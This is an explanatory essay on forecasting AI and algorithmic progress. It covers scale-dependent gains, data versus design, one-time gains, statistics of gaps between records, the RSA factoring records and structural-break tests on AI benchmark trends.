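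In the example, suppose training runs stay at 10²² operations after year 8. The gain over LSTMs then stays at 1,300, and the measured rate falls from 0.16 to zero even though researchers are no less inventive than before. Someone who had extended the trend for ten more years would have predicted a further 44-fold gain. In orders of magnitude per year,

measured rate = rate from new methods + 0.328 × growth rate of training runs,

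as long as the comparison is with LSTMs. A forecast therefore needs its own assumption about the growth of training runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies this using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With the actual growth of training runs, the gain up to 2025 was 21,400-fold. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and the halving time would have been 13 months instead of about 7. Most of that 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress would be much slower without another such switch.

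A legal limit that stops training runs from growing therefore also prevents some of the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the limit obsolete.

Forethought adds that scale dependence could also justify a higher forecast. Larger runs may reveal methods that are useless or undetectable at today's scale, in which case the past rate could be either too high or too low as a forecast. That is a good reason for wider uncertainty, but not a particular reason to expect a faster rate.

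### How far the experiments can be trusted

The largest LSTM run used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating the curve by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, holding fixed the result measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is well within that range, so the experiments can't show that it is too high. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more robust than the total. An earlier version of the work gave a total of 6,930-fold.

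The LSTM curve also comes from a single one-layer design. A two-layer version did worse at every size, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap between them. Similarly, people long considered SGD, a simple training method, unsuitable for Transformers until researchers found settings that made it nearly as good as the standard method.

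Small experiments also tend to leave out the innovations that matter most at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an earlier set of tests whose budget covered attention methods but not a full mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues also had to rely on the literature for mixture-of-experts.

They ran no experiments on training data, so the main rival explanation remains untested. One reason was that loss on a single collection of text isn't a fair way to compare networks trained on different collections.

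### Better data as the main cause

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that the gains credited to algorithms came mostly from data. For example, the language model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger dataset that is much closer to benchmark tasks. He bases the argument on experience in the field and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

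Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about two-thirds of their total on a logarithmic scale.

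Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, which again overstates the joint gain. When Patel and Han measured the newest recipe and newest data together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

These results are mostly compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their study doesn't cover the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also measured benchmark scores, which respond to well-chosen data more than loss on ordinary web text does.

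The share due to data might be smaller in large models. A small network has little room to store what it learns, so removing bad text helps it a lot, while a large one can benefit from a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites work in which filtering improved results at small budgets but eventually made them worse at large ones. But Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities recently improved during a year in which training computation grew little, which better data can explain but scale-dependent methods can't. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has tested data and design together near frontier scale.

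Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment were different selections from the same web crawl. Selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so much, but developers can also pay experts to write new material or have AI systems generate it.

### Gains that are available only once

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts improvements in language models into five kinds. Byrnes has never trained such a model and wrote the piece quickly, so the improvement sizes below are rough guesses.

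| Kind of improvement | Examples | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Transformers, mixture-of-experts | The Transformer, then probably under 10-fold since 2018 |
| Handling longer texts | Attention methods that use less memory | Important but unknown |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise numbers | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version |
| Data | Expert-written examples, training on a larger model's output | Important but unknown |
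| New abilities | Extended reasoning, image input | Not measurable as efficiency |

Tuning for hardware has a limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Developers have to redo much of this tuning whenever they change chips, and this repeated work can look like a continuing trend. Most of the tuning leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress.

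Byrnes tried the scheme on nanochat, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes's possible breakdown of this 600-fold fall is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from tuning, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from data. Only the total is measured, and Byrnes chose the parts to match it. If the parts are right, learning algorithms and data together reduced the computation 40-fold, or by 0.23 orders of magnitude per year, compared with 0.40 for the total fall in cost.

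The Chinchilla correction is a clearer case of a one-time gain. Once developers have the right balance between network size and data, they can't gain more by correcting it. The switch to Transformers is harder to classify. It can't be repeated either, but someone may invent another design that improves on Transformers by as much as Transformers improved on earlier designs.

### Comparing each year with the one before

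Tom Davidson, first author of the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gains, thinks that AI companies' own estimates largely avoid the problem of scale dependence. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is concerned with whether AI systems could rapidly speed up AI research without more hardware. For that forecast, the relevant rate is the one with training computation held constant. Davidson illustrates the difference with invented numbers:

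1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026, it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. The company estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.
3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this smaller model, so the gain at constant computation is 2.5.

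The corrected rate is 0.40 orders of magnitude per year, about a quarter lower than the measured rate of 0.52. The error is modest because the comparison includes only one year's growth in training runs. In the eight-year example, a company using this method would count the Transformer once, in the year it made the switch. A year later, both the old and new methods would be Transformers, so the measured gain would be a factor of 1, meaning no improvement. If the company compared every model with LSTMs instead, the comparison would include all the growth in training runs since the switch.

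This answers the objection well if companies measure progress this way. Davidson guesses that they do and asks them to publish the figures. The reply doesn't help with public estimates that fit one trend to a decade of models, such as the 22,000-fold figure.

The correction could also be too small. Researchers developed the 2026 methods in Davidson's example while their training runs were growing each year, and some methods look unpromising until the runs are large. Researchers might never have found such methods if computation had stopped growing, so retraining with less computation doesn't fully show what would have happened in that case.

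Even an error of a quarter in the estimated rate of progress can matter when a forecast is close to a threshold. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerated by itself in 49% of cases, with efficiency progress almost exactly at the rate required for this to happen. That model concerns the efficiency of running AI systems rather than training them, but a similar error in its rate could change the conclusion.

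### Recalculating the slope

A forecaster can check how much a trend depends on one-time gains as follows:

1. **List the innovations behind the trend.** Give each one a date and a gain in orders of magnitude. Use gains measured together where possible, because separate ones add up to too much.
2. **Separate out the effect of larger training runs.** For each scale-dependent innovation, record the gain at the scale where developers first used it, and treat any later growth in the gain as dependent on budgets.
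3. **Mark the gains that can't be repeated.** These include corrected mistakes, improvements that have reached a ceiling, and backlogs. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss in OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, which gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes largely to two years of research taking effect at once.
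4. **Remove the marked gains and recalculate.** Keep the full number of years, because the time spent waiting for those gains still passed.

Gundlach and colleagues' figures for the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 give these results:

| Gains included | Orders of magnitude | Per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.53 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Without the Chinchilla correction | 2.96 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
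| Without the switch to Transformers either | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

A forecaster should clearly leave out the Chinchilla correction. Leaving out the Transformer as well assumes that no comparable invention will follow, while keeping it assumes one every 11 years, based on a single case. A forecaster should report both rates, or use the lower one and add the chance of another large jump separately. Gains should be removed because of how they came about, not because of their size, since any record looks slow without its biggest improvements.

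Suppose the year-3 improvement in the invented series corrected a mistake in the original method. Excluding it leaves two orders of magnitude of improvement over the 12 years to today, so the rate falls from 0.25 to 0.17 orders of magnitude per year. The predicted reduction in computation over the next ten years drops from 320-fold to 46-fold.

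## What a long gap without improvement means

In the invented series, the computation needed fell to 1 unit in year 10 and is still 1 unit in year 12. An average rate counts those two years as slow progress whatever the reason, but the reason affects the forecast. Improvements may arrive at irregular times, the task may be close to a limit, people may have stopped trying, or the record may no longer capture their progress.

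| Explanation | Evidence for it | Forecast it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is ordinary for the past rate, and people are still working on the task | The past rate, with the gap included |
| A limit | A proof, or improvements that shrink towards a known floor | Little or no further progress on this measure |
| Lack of effort | Few attempts, and a known route to a new record that nobody has taken | Slow progress until someone tries, then perhaps several records at once |
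| An insensitive measure | Related measures keep improving | A new forecast on a better measure |

Chance comes first because it needs no special cause, and with so few records it explains more than people expect.

### Waiting times at a constant rate

The simplest model of chance gives every short period the same small probability of an improvement, no matter how long ago the last one came. If improvements arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of waiting at least s years is

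P(wait ≥ s) = exp(−λs).

To see why, divide the s years into n short periods, each with a probability λs/n of an improvement. The chance of no improvement in any period is (1 − λs/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λs) as n grows.

The forecaster first has to estimate λ, and the unfinished gap belongs in that estimate. A completed wait of w years contributes λ · exp(−λw) to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for a given λ. An unfinished gap of u years contributes only exp(−λu), because all we know is that the wait is at least that long. For completed waits of 3, 2 and 5 years and an unfinished one of 2, the product is

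λ³ · exp(−12λ),

which is largest when λ = 3/12 = 0.25 a year. Treating the unfinished gap as a completed wait would give 4/12, or 0.33, as if someone had set a record today.

At a rate of 0.25 improvements a year, a single wait has a 29% chance of lasting five years or more. The series had one wait that long, between years 5 and 10, but it had three waits in total, and the probability that at least one of three would last that long is 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. Someone who picks out the longest plateau in a record and calculates its probability as if it were the only wait will nearly always overestimate how surprising it is.

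The same calculation shows how strongly a gap without improvement counts against the old rate. The last two columns below compare how well two alternatives predict the gap, relative to an unchanged rate of 0.25.

| Years since last record | Chance at the old rate | Odds favouring a halved rate | Odds favouring a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 1.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
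| 8.8 | 11% | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 12 | 5% | 4.5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

After s years without an improvement, the odds for a halved rate over an unchanged one are exp(−0.125s) / exp(−0.25s), or exp(0.125s). They take nearly nine years to reach 3 to 1, which is late in year 18 of the invented series. Two years without an improvement is almost no evidence of a slowdown.

The forecaster still has to combine these odds with what they believed beforehand. Someone who gave a 10% chance that progress had stopped in year 10, and otherwise expected the old rate to continue, started at odds of 1 to 9. Five years without an improvement would change the odds to 3.5 to 9, a probability of 28%.

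A long gap doesn't make an improvement "due". If improvements arrive at a constant rate, the chance of waiting at least another five years is 29% whether the last record came yesterday or a decade ago.

The main weakness of this calculation is the uncertainty in λ. With three improvements in 12 years, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.05 to 0.73 a year, so the chance of a five-year gap could be from 3% to 77%. In the AlexNet series, a forecaster at the start of 2017 had seen one improvement in 55 months and was 27 months into a gap. At that rate, a gap this long had a 61% chance. At the rate of the full series, which nobody could have known yet, the chance was 19%. Neither figure is low enough to conclude that progress had stopped, and it did in fact continue.

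### A record that nobody has broken

Some tasks have a first result and no improvements at all, so the estimated rate is zero. That is plainly too confident. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If nothing has happened in T years, the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a silence satisfies exp(−λT) = 0.05, so

λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

If the invented task had stayed at 1,000 units for all 12 years, the upper limit would be 3/12, or 0.25 improvements a year, the same as the rate estimated for the series that improved three times. So 12 years without an improvement is barely enough to count against that rate.

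The rule gives an upper limit on the rate of improvement, not a best guess. Kadane's method for the maximum subarray problem has stood for 44 years, so the rule allows up to 0.07 improvements a year. The true rate is zero, because every method has to read the whole list.

Laplace's rule of succession does give a single estimate. If an improvement arrived in k of the past n years, the probability of one next year is

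(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After 12 years with no improvement, the rule gives a 1/14, or 7%, chance of an improvement in the next year. After n years with no improvement, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which is 10/23, or 43%, for the next ten years in this example. The rule assumes that, before seeing any data, every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This assumption is generous, because with no data the rule gives a 50% chance of an improvement in the first year, and it would give the same 50% for the first month if the forecaster counted in months. For a record with three improvements in 12 years, the rule gives 29% for the next year, compared with 22% from the constant-rate formula.

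Base rates are a better starting point where comparable tasks exist. In the 1970s, the best decade for textbook algorithm families, 4% of them improved each year. Even at that rate, a family has a 45% chance of going 20 years or more without improvement.

These calculations all assume that the probability of an improvement stays the same from year to year. It will change if researchers leave the field, run out of ideas or get much better tools, which are the possibilities a forecaster wants to investigate. The formulas can show whether a gap is unusually long, but they can't identify its cause.

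### Proved limits and practical ones

An algorithm that solves a problem in a certain number of steps sets an upper bound on the work the problem needs. A lower bound is a proof that every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented, needs at least a certain number of steps. When the two bounds grow at the same rate, no later algorithm can improve on that rate.

Sorting shows how such a proof can work. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and a sorting method has to distinguish between all of them. Each comparison of two items has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Twenty-one comparisons can distinguish only about 2.1 million, so any method that works by comparing items needs at least 22 in the worst case. For n items the minimum is log₂(n!), which grows like n log n. Existing methods already achieve that growth rate, so a plateau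 among comparison-based methods is not evidence about effort or luck.

It's unclear how often a limit explains a long gap. Around half of the problems in the survey that Li and colleagues cite are already at their limit, and a similar share of Sherry and Thompson's families barely improved, but these may not be the same problems. Sorting improved a good deal before it reached its limit, and other families may have stalled far from theirs. A forecaster can look up whether there is a proof that a particular problem has reached its limit, which is much better than guessing from the length of the gap.

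Without a proof, even experts can misjudge how much room is left. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes far fewer than the obvious n³ steps. Researchers then spent more than half a century lowering the exponent, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident it would eventually reach 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent can't go below 9/4, a value OpenAI's own method had reached in October. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 9/4 to 2 would have cut the number of steps by a factor of 10, ignoring constant factors, but that expected improvement was never possible.

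A lower bound can also be too weak to explain a plateau. The permanent is a number calculated from an n × n matrix, and the best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, in the same month, that methods built from additions and multiplications need more steps than any fixed power of n. The proofs rule out a fast method of this kind, but the gap between the bound and the best known method is still enormous, so they wouldn't explain another 20 years without improvement.

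Limits on growth rates also leave constant factors free to improve. AI benchmarks rarely come with a proven limit, so forecasters have to look for signs of a practical one, such as steadily shrinking improvements. These signs are easy to misread. The first four improvements in the AlexNet series were 0.63, 0.41, 0.28 and 0.08 orders of magnitude, which by mid-2018 strongly suggested that a floor was near, but the fifth was 0.24.

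### The RSA records and lack of effort

A record can also stand because breaking it is expensive or dull. One example is the record for factoring the RSA challenge numbers, a list that the company RSA published in 1991. Each number is the product of two secret primes, and the record is the largest one that anyone has publicly factored. The older names give the length in decimal digits and some others give it in bits, so RSA-896 is only ten decimal digits longer than RSA-260.

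All of the factorizations below used the number field sieve. Its work for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

and the last column uses this formula to compare the difficulty of each number with that of RSA-250. The dates and computing costs come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors the records.

| Number | Bits | Date | Reported computing | Work relative to RSA-250 |
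|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 900 core-years | 0.37 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | 6.7 |

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 after the factoring record had stood for six and a half years. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude, as Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026) stresses the short interval in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

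Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. In the roughly 17 years between the 768-bit record of 2009 and September 2026, the record was broken twice. At that rate, the probability of a second new record within 16 days of the first is about 1 in 200. The earlier two had also come within a few months of each other, from one team. Factoring records arrive in bursts because a team that has built the tools to factor one number can soon attempt the next. A forecaster should therefore treat the five records since 2009 as three bursts, counting the 2009 record as one, which makes the sample much smaller.

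A mathematical limit doesn't explain the gap either. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation and called it "certainly feasible". *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) records that RSA-250 took tens of thousands of machines a few months. So anyone willing to pay for about three times that computation, and to do the engineering, could probably have broken the record years earlier. But the prizes had ended long before, one more factored number teaches mathematicians little, and nobody did it until AI agents made the engineering easier.

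The agents adapted existing software. Lu used Cognition's coding agent, Devin, to move the open-source program CADO-NFS onto graphics processors, tune its settings and organise the runs. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, summarises Lu's account. The main run took about two weeks, and the whole calculation used computing worth around $414,000. Sieving, the search for numbers with a useful pattern of small factors, took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software in the same way for RSA-896, and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the running time as ten days.

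Probably very little of this was algorithmic progress. Lu said that there was no new factoring algorithm and that the practical cost of sieving had fallen about tenfold compared with the best public methods. The rate of algorithmic progress since February 2020 would be 0.15 orders of magnitude per year if the whole saving came from doing fewer operations, and zero if it all came from hardware and faster code. The true rate is probably much closer to zero, though better settings may have saved some operations. We can't narrow this down using the core-years and GPU-years in the table, because one graphics processor does the work of many cores.

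The two 2026 runs are easier to compare with each other. RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260 according to the formula, and factoring it took 2.2 times as many GPU-years. The small difference could come from the chips, so there is no sign of a further algorithmic gain between the two runs.

Algorithmic improvements contributed more to the older records. After a decade in which the record rose by only 27 bits, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) reported in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that factoring RSA-240 took much less computation than earlier records suggested. They credited "algorithmic variants and well-chosen parameters". The method had improved during that decade, but the record didn't reflect this until someone carried out the new factorization.

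The burst of 2026 also looks less dramatic against the longer trend. The record grew from 250 digits in February 2020 to 270 by September 2026. At the 5.5 digits a year that Grace found for earlier decades, it would have reached about 286.

In other cases, a forecaster can test for lack of effort by asking how many people have seriously tried to break the record lately, what an attempt would cost with known methods, and who would want the result. If a known method would break the record at an affordable price, the record is a poor guide to what is possible. The forecast should then allow for a sudden fall in the record as soon as someone has a reason to try or a cheaper way to do it.

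### When the measure stops registering progress

Lu also factored RSA-270 in November 2026. It has 895 bits, one fewer than RSA-896, so a list of records has no entry for that month. This is a trivial example of a measure missing real work. Omitting ResNet-50 from the AlexNet records was more serious, because its main idea later helped set a record.

A measure can also register an improvement that hardly matters in practice. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as a set of towns joined by cable. Finding one quickly is among the oldest problems in computer science, and the main results since 1926 are these, where m is the number of possible links:

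| Date | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Borůvka's algorithm | Slightly more than linear |
| 1995 | Karger, Klein and Tarjan, using random choices | m on average |
| 2000 | Chazelle, with no random choices | m · α |
| November 2026 | Khanna, Putterman and Song, with no random choices | m |

For 26 years, Chazelle's method was the best deterministic one, meaning one that makes no random choices. Aaronson then reported a linear-time replacement whose main ideas came from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. Laplace's rule would have given the old bound a 1 in 28 chance of being improved in the next year.

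The extra factor α in the old bound grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could physically exist, as Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*. The new growth rate could therefore speed up the computation on a real network by at most a factor of 4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, and differences in constant factors could easily cancel that out. Algorithms that make random choices had already been able to run in linear time on average since 1995.

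Solving this famous open problem in 2026 was a major result for theorists, but it changed almost nothing for someone forecasting the cost of planning a cable network, who had been missing almost nothing during the 26-year gap. The forecaster could have worked this out in advance from the lower bound. Any method has to look at every possible link at least once, so Chazelle's bound was never more than a factor of α from the limit. The new method removes that factor, and no one can improve the growth rate again.

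The opposite error, reading a gap as a slowdown, is more common with AI benchmarks, where a gap may mean only that the test has saturated. Repeating the analysis with a harder threshold, or on a newer test of similar skills, usually shows whether it has. If successively cheaper models are still reaching the harder target but not the easy one, progress has continued and the easy target is the problem. If related measures have all stopped improving at the same time, the test is probably not the cause.

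### Predicting a plateau before it arrives

Forecasters sometimes expect a limit before any gap has appeared. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's time horizon data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. A rising time horizon reflects bigger budgets as well as better methods, but a ceiling is just as hard to predict from a record of algorithmic progress.

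They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and σ is the same S-shaped function that stitching uses. The ceiling is γ, δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises, and δ₂ shifts it in time. The time horizon grows fastest at the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

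The trouble is that the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its top. Far below the ceiling, σ(x) is nearly equal to eˣ, so

h(d) ≈ γ · e^δ₂ · e^(δ₁d),

which is ordinary exponential growth. Doubling γ and subtracting ln 2 from δ₂ leaves it unchanged. The table shows three invented curves that all start at 1 and initially double about once a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
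|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 12 | 98 | 804 | 4,096 |

In year 3 the lowest and highest values differ by about 7%, far less than the error in a measured time horizon. By year 12 they differ by a factor of 42. The data can reveal the ceiling only once the curve has begun to bend, and noise in a few points can easily look like a bend.

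The fit also depends on how errors are measured. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models have the most influence on the fit. A 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon is 14 minutes, while a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds is less than a minute. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight for every model. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve was fitted on the scale used for this comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

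They also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for a language model's base abilities, b, and one for reasoning, r:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

The reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Because the two parts multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total growing after base abilities level off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each part levels off, and flattens after the last one. This is a plausible explanation of how a series of separate inventions could look like one smooth trend. They estimated that base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

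Later measurements cast doubt on the single S-curve almost immediately. Its midpoint fell between the releases of o3 (with a horizon of 94 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes), so its ceiling, which is twice its value at the midpoint, should lie between about 190 and 280 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same version of METR's test. That estimate had a very wide interval, so it wasn't decisive on its own.

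As a rough calculation, extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts still agreed. In the model with two curves, reasoning was then near half its ceiling, so it could at most double the total, to around 14 hours, if base abilities had already levelled off. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Changes in the test could account for much of the difference in level, since METR's January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but they explain the continued and faster growth much less convincingly. METR's original exponential also looks too low, since it would have given about 10 hours by November.

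The predicted date for the plateau was wrong, or at least too early. This doesn't refute the idea of overlapping S-curves, because another invention could always start a new one. Ge and colleagues said that progress would flatten without new breakthroughs, and that whether to expect one was a question for people who know the field. Fitting the existing curves more carefully can't answer that question.

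## Testing whether the trend has changed

Ge and colleagues predicted that progress in AI would soon slow. Most of the published tests have instead found an acceleration around 2024, and METR has now reported a second acceleration at a single company. The same tools can test for either change, but they work badly on short records.

Suppose a record has been improving by 0.30 orders of magnitude per year and then moves ahead of that trend. This could be a change of level, with a one-time gain of, say, 0.5 orders of magnitude followed by improvement at the old rate. It could also be a change of slope. If the yearly rate doubles, the lead over the old trend is 0.3 after one year, 0.6 after two and 3.0 after ten. The one-time gain gives the larger lead for most of the first two years, so early data can't show which change has happened. After ten years the two forecasts differ by 2.5 orders of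 magnitude, or about 320-fold.

The way time horizons are measured can also make the trend bend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If AI improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would seem to speed up as it entered that range and slow down as it left. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o3, from 2025, had one of about two hours, so the record crossed this range during the years when it seemed to accelerate.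 Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the overall growth is exponential.

The growth of a total can also speed up because its faster-growing parts come to make up more of it. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

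### Break tests on a short record

The economist Gregory Chow devised the standard test for a date fixed in advance. The forecaster fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared errors to get the residual sum of squares, RSS. The next step is to fit separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

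F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2] / [RSS of two lines / (n − 4)].

The 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second intercept and a second slope), and the 4 is the total number.

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 update, for example, eighteen models set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A possible break date from outside the data is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Fitting one line to the records leaves an RSS of 166.7, and fitting separate lines before and after that date leaves 19.3, so F is (147.4/2) / (19.3/14), or 53. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.74 only 5% of the time. The slope is 2.3 points a year before the date and 14.2 from then on.

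That apparently conclusive result depends heavily on GPT-4. The other four early records all fall between late February and June 2024. Without GPT-4, the slope of those four is 11.5 points a year and F drops to 7.1. GPT-4 was a real record and belongs in the data, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score runs from 121 to 130, which is wider than the whole rise in the record before September 2024.

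Forecasters seldom have evidence from outside the data that the trend changed on a particular date. More often they notice a bend and test for a break there. Richard Quandt proposed calculating the F statistic at every possible date and taking the largest value, but the largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed. If tests at ten dates were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%.

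Donald Andrews worked out stricter thresholds for this search. With two coefficients, a long series, and no candidate dates in the first or last 15% of it, F must exceed 5.86 instead of 3.00. Andrews derived these thresholds for series without a trend, so they are only a rough guide for a short record that climbs steadily.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error for one break, then for two, and so on, and tests whether each added break improves the fit enough to justify keeping it. With fifteen points and at least three in each segment, there are 10 possible positions for a single break and 28 possible combinations for two. Two breaks leave about five points per line, so a single point, such as GPT-4, can change a line's slope considerably.

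The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares descriptions of the data by adding a penalty for every parameter:

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n,

where k is the number of parameters. The description with the lowest BIC wins. For the ECI records, with the date fixed at September 2024, the results are:

| Description | Parameters | BIC, all 18 records | BIC, without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 45.9 | 15.8 |
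| Two parallel lines with a jump between them | 3 | 44.6 | 6.5 |
| Two separate lines | 4 | 12.8 | 8.9 |

With GPT-4 included, two separate lines describe the data best by a wide margin. Without it, a jump of 3.7 points, or about three months of progress, with no change of slope is best by a small margin. Whether the break looks like a change of slope or a change of level therefore depends on GPT-4 alone, but some kind of break describes the data best either way.

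The penalty is also weak for short records. With 15 points, two lines have a lower BIC than one if they cut the RSS by 30%, while the cut must be 42% to pass Chow's test. A forecaster who has searched for the break date should count it as another parameter, which raises the cut required under BIC to 42% as well.

The invented series is too short for either method. It has four records, so two lines through two points each fit perfectly. The RSS is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so BIC favors two lines whatever the records are. Chow's test is undefined because n − 4 is zero. Carrying the records forward only hides the problem. With yearly values and a break at year 5, F is 2.7, below the threshold of 4.3. With monthly values, F is 35, above the threshold of 3.1, although the series still contains only three improvements.

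### The acceleration of 2024

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, contained the first hint that the trend had changed. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. The estimate of the faster rate used only about six models.

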